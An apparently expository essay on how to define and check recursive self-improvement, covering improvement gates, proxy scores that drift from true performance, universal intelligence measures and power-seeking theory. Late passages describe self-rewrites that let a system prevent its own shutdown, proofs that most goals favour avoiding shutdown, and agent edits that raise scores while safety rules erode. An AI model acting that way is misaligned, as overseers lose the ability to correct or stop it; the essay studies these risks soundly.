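An agent can sometimes benefit from losing an ability. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man hands over the gold in his safe. The man takes a drug that temporarily makes him completely irrational. In the lines that *Rational Irrationality* (2005) quotes, he tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them, and when tortured he cries that it is agony, so please go on. The robber can no longer force him to open the safe, because a threat works only on someone who will act to prevent the threatened harm.

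The man might hurt himself or his children while the drug lasts, but he has no gun, and Parfit considers this risk small compared with the risk that the robber will kill them all. Taking the drug was the right choice by the standard the man held beforehand, but that doesn't make his behavior under the drug rational. Parfit holds that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a motive that it was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose. He defended the same view in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* (2001). An agent can therefore have good reason to simplify itself even if its simpler successor reasons badly.

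The drug also wears off. If its effects were permanent, the man might save his children from the robber and then be unable to look after them. His position would be much closer to that of an agent that accepts the simpleton gambit.

### What can no longer be done, learned or undone

Judging whether a simplification is harmful requires a standard. An evaluator must then check which abilities required by that standard the system has lost, what it can no longer learn, and whether anyone can undo the change.

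Each of these abilities can make up for the loss of another. If the greenhouse controller deletes its frost routine in a place that never has frost, the grower loses nothing. If frost does come, a controller that can still learn may work out a new routine, perhaps after losing a crop. If it can't learn, the grower can restore last year's version from a saved copy. The loss is permanent only if the controller needs the routine, can't relearn it, and can't be restored from a saved copy.

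| Simplification | Can no longer do | Can no longer learn | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qβ RNA in test tubes | produce viruses | unclear, though similar RNA evolved resistance to a chemical that slows copying | grow a frozen sample from an earlier transfer |
| Tierra program cut to 45 instructions | copy itself without a host | little, since a descendant evolved a way around its hosts' immunity | reload a longer program from disk |
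| Weaker proof system | start as long a chain of approved successors | nothing about everyday tasks | have someone outside add the stronger assumptions |
| Memory cut to three bits | store more than eight rules | most thresholds | restore the memory |
| Drug in the robbery | respond sensibly to threats | perhaps a little, for a while | wait |

People often correct an AI system by training it, so undoing a change often depends on the system's ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the utility-learning tension to this problem. The system has to learn from human feedback, so a self-modification that damages learning can also make later correction ineffective. The designers might then have to replace the system.

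The test covers only the losses that someone thinks to look for. A grower who has never seen frost would probably approve deleting the frost routine. A saved copy protects against losses that nobody thought to look for, if the system can't alter the copy and someone notices the problem in time to restore the copy.

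## Improvement as a higher score on a fixed measure

The simplest way to define improvement is with a fixed score *J* that assigns every program a number. Version *q* improves on version *p* if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). Under this definition, either two programs tie or one is better than the other.

The score must be completely specified, and even speed is not a score until someone decides which inputs count. Suppose an old sorting program takes *n*² steps to sort *n* items and its successor takes 1,000*n*. Computer scientists would usually call the successor's method better because its number of steps grows more slowly. But with 100 items it takes 100,000 steps where the old program takes 10,000, and it takes fewer steps only above 1,000 items. Yampolskiy warns that constant factors like this 1,000 can reverse which of two algorithms is better in practice.

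A rising score also doesn't make improvement recursive. Either the score must measure a system's ability to produce good successors, or the definition must cover the whole series of successors.

### Mahoney's improving sequences

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney wrote a definition of the second kind in 2008. As Yampolskiy reports it, a goal is a function *G* that assigns a number to every possible output. A program *P* takes a time limit *t* as input and runs for at most *t* steps. Its output, *P*(*t*), is written as a positive whole number, or 0 if it hasn't finished. *P* has the goal *G* if, beyond some point, extra time never lowers *G*(*P*(*t*)) and enough extra time always raises it.

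Program *Q* improves on *P* if both have the goal *G*, *Q* scores higher at some time limit, and *P* does not overtake *Q* later. (The last condition is the most natural reading of Yampolskiy's printed version, which is missing some logical symbols.) An improving sequence is an infinite series *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃, … in which each program improves on the one before.

Mahoney also has every program output the code of another program when given the special input −1. *P*₁ is recursively self-improving with respect to *G* if *P*ₙ(−1) = *P*ₙ₊₁ for every *n* and the series is an improving sequence.

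This definition is easy to satisfy. Let *G* be the size of the number a program outputs. Let *P*ₙ output its time limit multiplied by *n*, except that when given −1 it outputs a copy of itself with *n* increased by one. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the first program outputs 1,000, the second 2,000 and the third 3,000. Each successor improves on its parent forever, although only the stored value of *n* changes. Mahoney called his own example program "rather trivial".

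The definition also excludes some systems that most people would want to include. A program that plays checkers perfectly can't raise its score with more time, so it doesn't have a goal in Mahoney's sense. The same is true of any program working toward a best possible result. A system that improves itself enormously a hundred times and then stops doesn't count, because its series is finite.

Denis (2008) objected to the definition in *Re: A model of RSI*, on the mailing list where Mahoney had announced it, arguing that there is no real difference between a program and its data, so a program that "rewrites itself" is just a program running. Mahoney agreed and conceded that his definitions did not distinguish recursive self-improvement from an ordinary program whose output gets better with more time. One fixed program could contain *P*₁, spend part of its time generating successors, and then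 run the latest. Its code would never change, but anyone who saw only its outputs could not tell it from a program that rewrites itself.

### Complexity and ability

Mahoney also proved that in a recursively self-improving series, the algorithmic complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than log *n*. A program's algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it, with no limit on time or memory.

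To describe *P*ₙ, one needs only *P*₁, the number *n*, and a fixed instruction to run each program to get its successor until the *n*th appears. *P*₁ and the instruction have fixed lengths, and writing *n* in binary takes about log₂ *n* digits. Describing the thousandth program therefore takes roughly 10 more bits than describing the first, and describing the billionth takes roughly 30 more.

*Is there a model for RSI?*, an earlier message in which Mahoney asked for a model of recursive self-improvement, lists a cruder argument that a machine cannot output a machine more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc refuted this with a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in the copy. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original. Some descendant must therefore be the first to exceed the original's complexity, so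 its parent has output a machine more complex than itself.

A program can't output another program whose complexity exceeds its own by more than a constant, as a commenter points out under *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*. This limit alone would allow complexity to grow in proportion to *n*. Mahoney's bound is much tighter because it applies to the whole series at once.

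Yampolskiy concludes from the bound that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. But the proof never uses *G*. It applies to any series in which each program determines the next, including a series that gets worse at every step. To prove that the bound limits improvement, someone would also have to show that a higher score requires higher complexity.

For most measures, a higher score doesn't mean the system has improved. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky points out that adding random bits to a system would raise its complexity without making it better at mathematics. Greater usefulness doesn't require greater complexity either. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, observes that a billion personal computers can do far more than one but are probably not vastly more complex, since a short description of one computer plus "make a billion" covers most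 of the description.

The definition of complexity also ignores running time. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) separates the length of a description from the work needed to get a result from it. In one example, a program searches for the one string of *n* binary digits that passes a test. If *n* is 20 and the right string is the last one tried, the program makes 1,048,576 tests. Each correct digit it is given in advance halves the number of strings to try.

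Now suppose the program stores the answer in its successor. The successor does the same job with a single test, which is about a millionth of the work. Its complexity has risen by at most a constant, because the original program already determined the answer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the general point that Kolmogorov complexity assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and that computation can create useful information for an observer with limited computing power.

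Yampolskiy gives an informal impossibility proof that depends on the same assumption. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it rewrites itself and the new version solves the problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original could solve it, which contradicts the premise. *Complexity and Intelligence* compares this kind of reasoning to the idea that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. Solving a problem and building something that solves it may be equivalent given unlimited time, but they differ under any score with a deadline.

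The bound does matter for a few scores. To decide correctly whether each program up to some size halts, a program must itself have a complexity of at least about that size. If *J* were the largest size a program could handle in this way, *J* could grow no faster than log *n* along Mahoney's series. Yudkowsky notes that even here complexity sets only an upper limit, and he expects real programs to fall far below it.

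The bound also assumes a closed system. A greenhouse controller can't work out from its own code whether there will be frost tonight, however often it rewrites itself, but it can read a thermometer. McCabe adds that the input to any real device is so complex that the bound hardly matters.

### Scoring a program by what it leads to

If ability depends on work as well as information, a score for recursive self-improvement can include the work. Sunehag requires each successor to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources. If one version needs 1,000 hours of computing to cut its error rate by a tenth, the next might need 800 for a comparable cut. This is stricter than requiring each version to be better than the last, because versions could keep improving while each gain took more work than the one before. The requirement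 also needs a second score to establish which improvements are comparable.

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wenyi Wang, 2018) presents an earlier model with a finite set of programs. Each has a score *S* that measures how far it still has to go, so lower is better. The current program generates another, which replaces it if the new program's score is lower. Each program generates others with fixed probabilities, so the process is a Markov chain, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one.

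Wang chooses one program as the target (*p*₁ in the worked example) and defines the score of every other program as the expected number of steps to reach it. Scoring the programs in order, starting with those nearest the target, keeps this definition from being circular, even though the number of steps depends on which replacements the gate accepts and the gate uses the score.

| Program | What it generates | Score (expected steps to *p*₁) |
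|---|---|---|
| *p*₁ | irrelevant, since the process has arrived | 0 |
| *p*₂ | *p*₁ with probability 0.75, *p*₃ with 0.25 | 1.33 |
| *p*₃ | each of the four with probability 0.25 | 2.67 |
| *p*₄ | *p*₂ with probability 0.58, itself with 0.42 | 3.06 |

At first only *p*₁ has a score. *p*₂ generates *p*₁ with probability 0.75, so it needs 1/0.75, or about 1.33, steps on average. *p*₃ would need an average of 4 steps if it had to generate *p*₁ directly. Once *p*₂ has a score, the gate can also accept *p*₂ on the way to *p*₁, which reduces the average to 2.67. From *p*₄, the process takes about 1.72 steps on average to reach *p*₂ and then another 1.33 to reach *p*₁.

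Wang simulated randomly generated systems of up to about a million (2²⁰) programs, starting from a program that picks among all of them at random. The expected number of steps to reach the target grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling added a roughly constant number of steps. Picking at random until the target appeared would take about a million steps in the largest system.

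However, someone has to calculate the scores first, which Wang acknowledges takes longer than checking every program to find the target. The simulations are evidence that a self-modifying process can be very efficient if it has an excellent guide, but they don't show where a real system would get one. Wang suggests testing programs on design tasks that people can evaluate, which would replace the exact score with a proxy.

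The score in this model also doesn't measure how well a program does any other job. A greenhouse controller that kills every plant but usually writes a perfect successor would rank just behind the perfect one. This is a reasonable way to rank stages of a process as long as nobody has to use the intermediate versions.

### A candidate that is good if rejected

Wang's score takes a lot of computation, but it is computable. Moser and colleagues ask what a gate can guarantee when the true score need not be computable. They call a gate sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts every real improvement. Their first theorem is that no gate can be both sound and complete if it must reach a decision about every pair of programs.

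The proof uses a very simple score: *J*(*p*) is 1 if program *p*, given the input 0, eventually halts and outputs 1, and it is 0 otherwise. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so *J*(*p*) = 0. Suppose someone has a gate that is both sound and complete. One can then write a candidate *q* that works as follows:

1. Run the gate on the question of whether *q* should replace *p*.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
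3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no better than *p*, so accepting it was a mistake. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is better than *p*, so rejecting it was also a mistake.

The program *q* must refer to its own code in the first step, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that it can. The gate always returns a decision, so *q* always completes that step.

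The argument works for any *J* that depends only on a program's behavior, not on how it is written, as long as some possible behavior scores higher than another. If every program had the same score, a gate that rejected everything would be sound and complete, because there would be no improvements to miss.

Moser and colleagues accept that the theorem is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result which implies that no program can decide every question of this kind about what programs do. Their construction goes further by supplying a specific candidate that defeats the gate. It also applies to an easier task, in which a search procedure only has to return one improvement from a list that contains at least one. The list can consist of copies of *p* and one program that outputs 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 otherwise. A computer-checked proof covers both results.

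Adding randomness to the gate doesn't avoid this result. If a gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on every pair, a deterministic program can try all the possible coin flips and return the majority answer. That program would be sound and complete, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write the candidate on which the gate fails, but that candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, but this doesn't show that the person would judge correctly.

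### What limits restore

The guarantees hold again if the gate limits what it examines. Moser and colleagues give each program at most *T* steps to output 1, and call the result the bounded score. They also limit the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. The gate simulates everything within those limits and returns the first proposal whose bounded score is higher than the current program's. It never returns a proposal that doesn't raise the bounded score, and it always finds one that does if the proposals include one and each is generated within its time limit.

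This can take a lot of computation, but the amount is finite. If there are 100 proposals, with a limit of a million steps to generate each one and another million to test it, the gate simulates at most 201 million steps, including the test of the current program.

The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes more than *T* steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can grow from one round to the next if the gate can calculate them in advance.

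What the gate now guarantees is a rise in the bounded score, which is only a proxy for the true one. The earlier example with four tasks and a time limit is one case of a general construction. With 2*k* tasks, there is a series of *k* updates in which every update raises the proxy score by one and lowers the true score by one. For *k* = 5 there are ten tasks:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Proxy score | True score |
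|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| *p*₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| *p*₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| *p*₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| *p*₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| *p*₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast enough to pass and destroys another slow one. The benchmark already counts a task solved too slowly as a failure, so the gate detects the gain but not the loss. Nobody has interfered with the measurement, as an agent with a delusion box would, and no program refers to the gate. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measured a similar drift in real AI agents, whose gates accepted edits that raised task scores while overlapping safety rules disappeared.

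Moser and colleagues recommend periodically testing with a larger time limit. To discover the loss, engineers have to run *p*₀ or another early version under the larger limit, as well as *p*₅. By the last round the two scores agree, because *p*₅ has no slow solutions left. An engineer who gave only *p*₅ unlimited time would get 5 again and might conclude that the benchmark had been accurate all along. It is an open question how fast the scores can diverge when the system adapts to the schedule of these tests.

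### Gates that work in practice

None of these results rules out self-improvement. A gate may fail on the candidate built to defeat it and still correctly classify every candidate that a particular system produces. Soundness alone is also easy to guarantee by rejecting every candidate, as is completeness by accepting every one.

A more useful sound gate accepts only updates that come with a proof of improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. With their two-valued score, proving that *q* beats *p* can require proving that *p* runs forever, and no reliable proof system proves every truth of that kind. A system with this gate could still improve many times, but it would have to reject changes it could not prove were improvements.

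Engineers can also accept a small chance of error. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. An agent's true score is its average reward, between 0 and 1, over all the tasks that users bring. The agent proposes changes in response to its failures, so a change could fix those failures but break something that worked.

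Their gate sets a minimum for the gain on failed tasks and a maximum for the average change, up or down, on tasks that had gone well. Suppose the agent fails 30 percent of the time, and the gate allows an average change of 0.05 on the other 70 percent. In the worst case, all of that change is a loss, which lowers the overall average by 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. If the gain on failed tasks raises the overall average by at least 0.06, the agent has improved by at least 0.025.

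The gate has to estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks, so it also subtracts a margin for error. Cai and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that the gate adopts a change that isn't an improvement. If that limit is 0.25 percent per step, then after 20 steps there is at least a 95 percent chance that the total gain is no smaller than the sum of the gains the gate guaranteed. The steps don't have to be independent, but the guarantee shrinks if users start to bring different tasks.

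This gate eventually stops confirming improvements. If the agent fails 10 percent of the time, the allowed change is still 0.05 and the estimation errors add up to 0.02, the gate can't confirm any improvement once the average reward reaches 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.935. Better versions may exist, but their gains are too small to outweigh the worst-case loss the gate assumes. Cai and colleagues get past this ceiling with a second rule that uses evidence about each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the maximum. A system that has stopped improving under a strict gate may therefore still be far from its own limit.

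### Who chooses the score

These results are exact because *J* stays fixed, and they don't depend on whether *J* measures something good. If we replace *J* with −*J*, every improvement becomes a decline and vice versa, but Moser and colleagues' first theorem still holds because −*J* also depends only on behavior. Cai and colleagues' guarantee would also hold for an agent whose reward was 1 for annoying its users and 0 for helping them.

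Even the drift from 10 to 5 is a loss only if answers that come after the time limit count. Someone who needs every answer within the limit would take the benchmark as the true score. By that standard, *p*₀ was useless and each of the five updates was a real improvement. The two readings share the same mathematics and differ only on what the program is for.

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney asked for simple agents that could improve themselves without relying on an external intelligence test or fitness function. Three months later, in a message that Denis quotes, he wrote that the agents must know what the goal is, how to compute it, and how to test themselves or their offspring for progress toward it. He therefore excluded evolution and human education, in which the agents and the larger process have different goals. This moves the test inside the agent, but the agent has to start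 with the test, so whoever wrote the first program still chose it.

A fixed score also can't account for the discovery that the score itself was wrong. Suppose the grower has used moist days as the score for years and then finds that slightly drier soil produces better tomatoes. A controller that switched to drier soil would score lower on the original *J*. The grower can replace *J* with a score for flavor, but the old score can't justify that replacement. Some changes that the old gate accepted may also turn out to have been mistakes.

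## Improvement across many tasks without a single measure

A single fixed score is hardest to justify for a system that does several different jobs. Yampolskiy, who compared a chess program with a poker program, calls this difficulty the "multidimensionality of optimization". Suppose version A scores 90 at chess and 40 at poker, and rewrites itself into version B, which scores 60 at chess and 80 at poker. Whether the rewrite is an improvement depends on how heavily each game is weighted.

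| Weight on chess | Weight on poker | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 55 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 65 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 75 | 66 |

The versions tie when chess has 4/7 of the weight, or about 57 percent. A scores higher if chess has more weight than that and B if it has less, but how they play doesn't determine which weight is right. The result also depends on the units. If the poker scores were out of 50 instead of 100, A would have 90 in chess and 20 in poker, B would have 60 and 40, and equal weights would favor A by 55 to 50.

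Yampolskiy suggests that people mainly want such systems to become more intelligent, and that IQ tests adapted to machines could approximate intelligence. IQ tests are informative about people because those who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others. If a version of a program that did better on one task always did better on the others, the weights given to the tasks wouldn't matter. But a program that rewrites itself may be able to trade one ability for another, as A did.

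### Dominance

One way to avoid weights is to call a change an improvement only if the new version dominates the old one, meaning it scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. Version C, with 95 at chess and 50 at poker, would dominate A, and it would beat A under any choice of weights. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so dominance leaves them unranked. Dominance also doesn't depend on the units, because it doesn't require adding chess scores to poker scores.

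The drawback of dominance is that it ranks fewer pairs of versions as the list of tasks grows. Suppose a rewrite has a 90 percent chance of raising the score on each task, independently of the others, and otherwise lowers it. The chance that it raises every score is about 35 percent with 10 tasks, but only about 1 in 38,000 with 100. Most people would call a rewrite that helped on 90 tasks and hurt on 10 an improvement, but neither version dominates the other. Counting which version wins more tasks would rank more pairs, but it can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

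Partial agreement about weights is sometimes enough to rank A and B. If everyone gives chess between 60 and 80 percent of the weight, they all prefer A. If their weights range from 50 to 70 percent, some of them prefer B, so A and B stay unranked.

### Every environment at once

Someone still has to choose the list of tasks, because no policy dominates any other if the list includes every computable environment. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, for a setting where an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. The agent's score in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

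The proof builds an environment that protects a given policy from any rival:

1. Suppose the rival dominates the policy. The rival must then do better in some environment, so the two must act differently at some point.
2. Take the first point in that environment's history at which they choose different actions. Until then, they have acted in the same way and seen the same things.
3. Build a new environment that replays this shared history. If the next action is the policy's choice, the environment gives a reward of 1 forever. After any other action, it gives 0 forever.
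4. The policy does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival doesn't dominate it.

Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment". A computer can always simulate it, because the simulation only has to store a finite history and one action. In the greenhouse example, version D never waters the tomatoes, but it would do better than version B if someone had filled the water tank with weedkiller. So B doesn't dominate D if the list includes a greenhouse like that.

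Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random. If the policy takes some action 60 percent of the time and the rival takes it 50 percent of the time, the buddy environment rewards that action.

If every computable environment counts, Yampolskiy's claim that no change is strictly an improvement is literally true. Hutter had proved that no policy dominates AIXI, the idealized agent that Yampolskiy expects self-improving systems to resemble. The theorem shows that this does not set AIXI apart, because no policy dominates a policy that does nothing either.

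Considering fewer environments doesn't necessarily help. The buddy environment needs only finitely many states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments that include all the simple traps of this kind. Dominance becomes useful again only when someone chooses to exclude environments like the greenhouse with the weedkiller.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

Another approach keeps every computable environment but gives the strange ones very little weight. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version, now known as Legg-Hutter intelligence, assigns each policy π the number

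Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here *V*(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in environment μ, and the definition includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments.

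*Universal Intelligence* justifies the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. It illustrates this with a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note and each "no" loses it. After a dozen rounds an intelligent player says "yes" every time, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" in round 13. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. The game works like a buddy environment for the dim player. Legg-Hutter intelligence can still rank the intelligent player higher, because games in which the obvious pattern continues are simpler and so have more weight.

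The measure gives sensible answers for some simple rewrites. For example, a program might keep a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and usually take that action. It can't learn a game that gives a reward only when each action differs from the one before. A successor whose table covers the last two steps can learn to alternate, and *Universal Intelligence* ranks it higher. By Leike's theorem, the older program must do better in some environment, but that environment may have too little weight to affect the ranking. Both programs also rank above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

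Legg-Hutter intelligence depends on an agent's behavior over its whole life, including its behavior after it modifies itself. Greenhouse versions B and C water identically on the first day, but they would get very different scores over a long life because C turns into D.

However, the measure does not account for efficiency. The environment waits for the agent to act, so a rewrite that only makes a program a thousand times faster leaves its score unchanged. *Universal Intelligence* defends this by arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about intelligence, but leaving out efficiency makes the measure an odd standard for self-modification, since many useful rewrites only save time.

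A gate also could not apply the measure directly, because no program can compute *K*. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes a practical test difficult to build. One possible test would generate random programs that describe environments and try the agent in each. Yampolskiy adds that a self-improving system would have to test for intelligence above its own level, which he considers an unsolved problem.

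### How the reference machine changes the ranking

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity therefore requires a reference machine, a universal computer that fixes the language. Changing the machine changes every length by at most a constant, the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other. That constant is harmless for many purposes, but here a difference of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

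Much less than that can reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose only chess and poker count, and on one machine chess takes 20 bits to describe and poker takes 22. Chess then has four times the weight of poker, and A wins by 80 to 64. On another machine, where chess takes 22 bits and poker takes 20, B wins by 76 to 50.

Leike and Hutter show how much Legg-Hutter intelligence can depend on the choice of reference machine. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. But some other reference machines put 99 percent of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the measure uses one of these machines instead, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

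A policy that does nothing can also come within any chosen margin of the highest achievable score. This requires a machine that gives most of the weight to altered copies of ordinary environments. Each copy behaves like the original as long as the agent does nothing, but any other action leads to a reward of 0 forever.

An agent that starts with these weights as its beliefs will probably keep them. While it does nothing, the altered copies and the originals look identical, so it never gets evidence against the threat. It will act only if it expects almost no reward from doing nothing. Leike and Hutter call such beliefs a "dogmatic prior". The same construction works for any computable policy, including a terrible one, so a version of AIXI built on the wrong machine can score close to the minimum on the original measure.

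Prediction is much less sensitive than action to the choice of machine. A system that only predicts a sequence sees the next item whether or not its guess was right, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent that acts may never see what would have happened if it had acted differently, and may be unable to recover from a single mistake.

### The search for a natural machine

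The obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. *Universal Intelligence* had already conceded that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but said that the choice among simple machines should make little difference for highly intelligent agents. It also reported that the ranking of its simple examples did not change much across natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and hope their results will help others work out what a natural machine would be.

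In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural weighting of universal machines. He had the machines simulate one another at random, with shorter simulation programs more likely, and looked at how often each machine came up in the long run. Those frequencies would have been the weights, but they don't exist because the process never converges.

One could instead require that an acceptable machine and a standard one can each imitate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the standard machine. Their own figures also suggest that the limit on program length would have to be quite strict to exclude a dogmatic machine that favors doing nothing. If such a machine makes the agent follow that policy unless the agent expects a reward below 0.001, it needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the standard machine. The length of the program that the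 standard machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one depends partly on the complexity of the favored policy, and doing nothing is a very simple policy.

In 2016, Leike's thesis still described the choice of machine as a big open question. Some critics reject the approach itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

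The reply still has some force, because although the extreme cases show that the definition alone doesn't fix a ranking, they don't show that every ranking is arbitrary. If A beat B on all the simple machines anyone had thought to try, that would be decent evidence that A was more broadly capable, as when everyone gives chess at least 60 percent of the weight. The strength of this evidence would depend on how well the machines were chosen.

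Leike finds one nontrivial standard that requires no weights, called asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if, in every environment under consideration, its expected reward from its current situation approaches the best that any policy could get from there. Some known agents achieve this, although AIXI does not. But performance over any finite period doesn't count, so an agent can waste its first million steps and still qualify. And if a greenhouse controller falls into a trap by killing all its plants, every action is then equally useless, so whatever it does is optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must even explore possible traps, in case one contains something valuable.

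### Keeping every earlier skill

A more practical approach is to apply dominance to a list of tasks that grows over time. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a system that invents its own tasks and modifies itself to solve them. At each step, it searches for a pair consisting of a new task and a modified version of itself, and accepts the pair only if it can show three things:

- The current version cannot solve the new task.
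- The modified version can.
- The modified version can still solve every task already on the list.

Every accepted version therefore dominates its predecessor on the list at that time. Buddy environments don't interfere, because only environments on the list count. Tasks can include limits on time and memory, so solving an old task faster can count as solving a new one. This gives credit for efficiency gains that Legg-Hutter intelligence ignores.

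Whether PowerPlay keeps A or B depends on which came first. If the system starts as A and its list includes a score of 80 at chess, it will reject B, which scores only 60. If it starts as B and its list includes a score of 70 at poker, it will reject A, which scores lower. From either starting point, it could accept a version that scores 90 at chess and 80 at poker. PowerPlay preserves whichever skills the system acquired first, but it doesn't determine whether A or B is better.

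PowerPlay also protects only the tasks on its list. In Moser and colleagues' ten-task example, the starting program solved every task, but too slowly for the benchmark. PowerPlay would have prevented the later losses if its list had given those tasks longer time limits. With only the benchmark's limits, it could have accepted all five updates.

A system that chooses its own tasks might choose trivial ones forever, using new memory for each. Schmidhuber argues that this can't continue once the memory is full, because the system must then reuse the same code for several tasks. He expects reuse to begin much earlier on many computers, because a new task that existing code partly solves is often easier to find. He accepts that the search is greedy, so a supply of easy tasks may delay the hard ones.

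The designers choose which tasks the system can invent, which modifications it can make and how it searches. One version of the search gives more time to shorter programs, so a preference for simplicity still affects the order in which tasks join the list. These choices don't guarantee that the new skills will be useful to anyone. Schmidhuber notes that practicing self-invented tasks may even make the system slower to solve a task that a person sets, although users can add their own tasks to the list.

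Requiring a system never to forget anything is a severe restriction, and Schmidhuber offers a softer version. It adds up the system's size and the time it needs for all the tasks so far, subtracts a reward for each task solved, and accepts any change that lowers the total by enough. If forgetting one task raises the total by 200, a change that also saves 10 steps on each of 30 other tasks lowers it by 100 overall and can pass. The system can now make trades like the one between A and B, but only because the designers have again chosen weights, this time by setting the rewards and how much time and size count.

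### Power averaged over goals

Instead of asking which tasks a system can do now, one can ask how many different goals it could still achieve. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an ideal agent could do from there. Each goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the world. In symbols, if *V*\*(*s*) is the best achievable total reward from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which each step of delay multiplies a reward:

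power of *s* = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If it can either stay or move once to another state and remain there, it can choose the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average is 9/10.

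Turner and colleagues compare states of a fixed environment, not versions of a program, so applying their idea to self-modification would require treating the program as part of the state. An agent that accepts the simpleton gambit would then have entered a state close to a dead end, because it can take only one action from then on. But the definition assumes that the agent uses its options as well as possible, so a version could have a lot of power by this measure and still use it badly.

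The average also depends on which goals it includes and how likely each one is. If the only goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore ask which state has more power for most goals. They take any set of goals, with any probabilities, and consider every way of rearranging the rewards among the states.

For example, suppose exactly one of three places contains a prize. From one state an agent can reach only the first place, while from another it can reach either of the other two. The second state is better in two of the three arrangements. In general, if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has more power than the second in at least as many rearrangements as it has less.

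This avoids choosing a particular set of goals, but it counts every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice. The grower's goals all involve live tomatoes, so it doesn't matter to the grower that a controller could also do well in thousands of arrangements that reward dead ones.

An increase in power can make a system worse by its designers' standard. For example, a rewrite that let a system prevent its own shutdown would give it more options, but the people who might need to stop it would lose the option of shutting it down. The same paper proves that when an ideal agent cares about its average reward over the long run, most goals make it better to avoid shutdown, because the agent can't reach any other state afterward. The proof covers only ideal agents in environments with finitely many states.

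## Improvement as judged by the agent before and after the change

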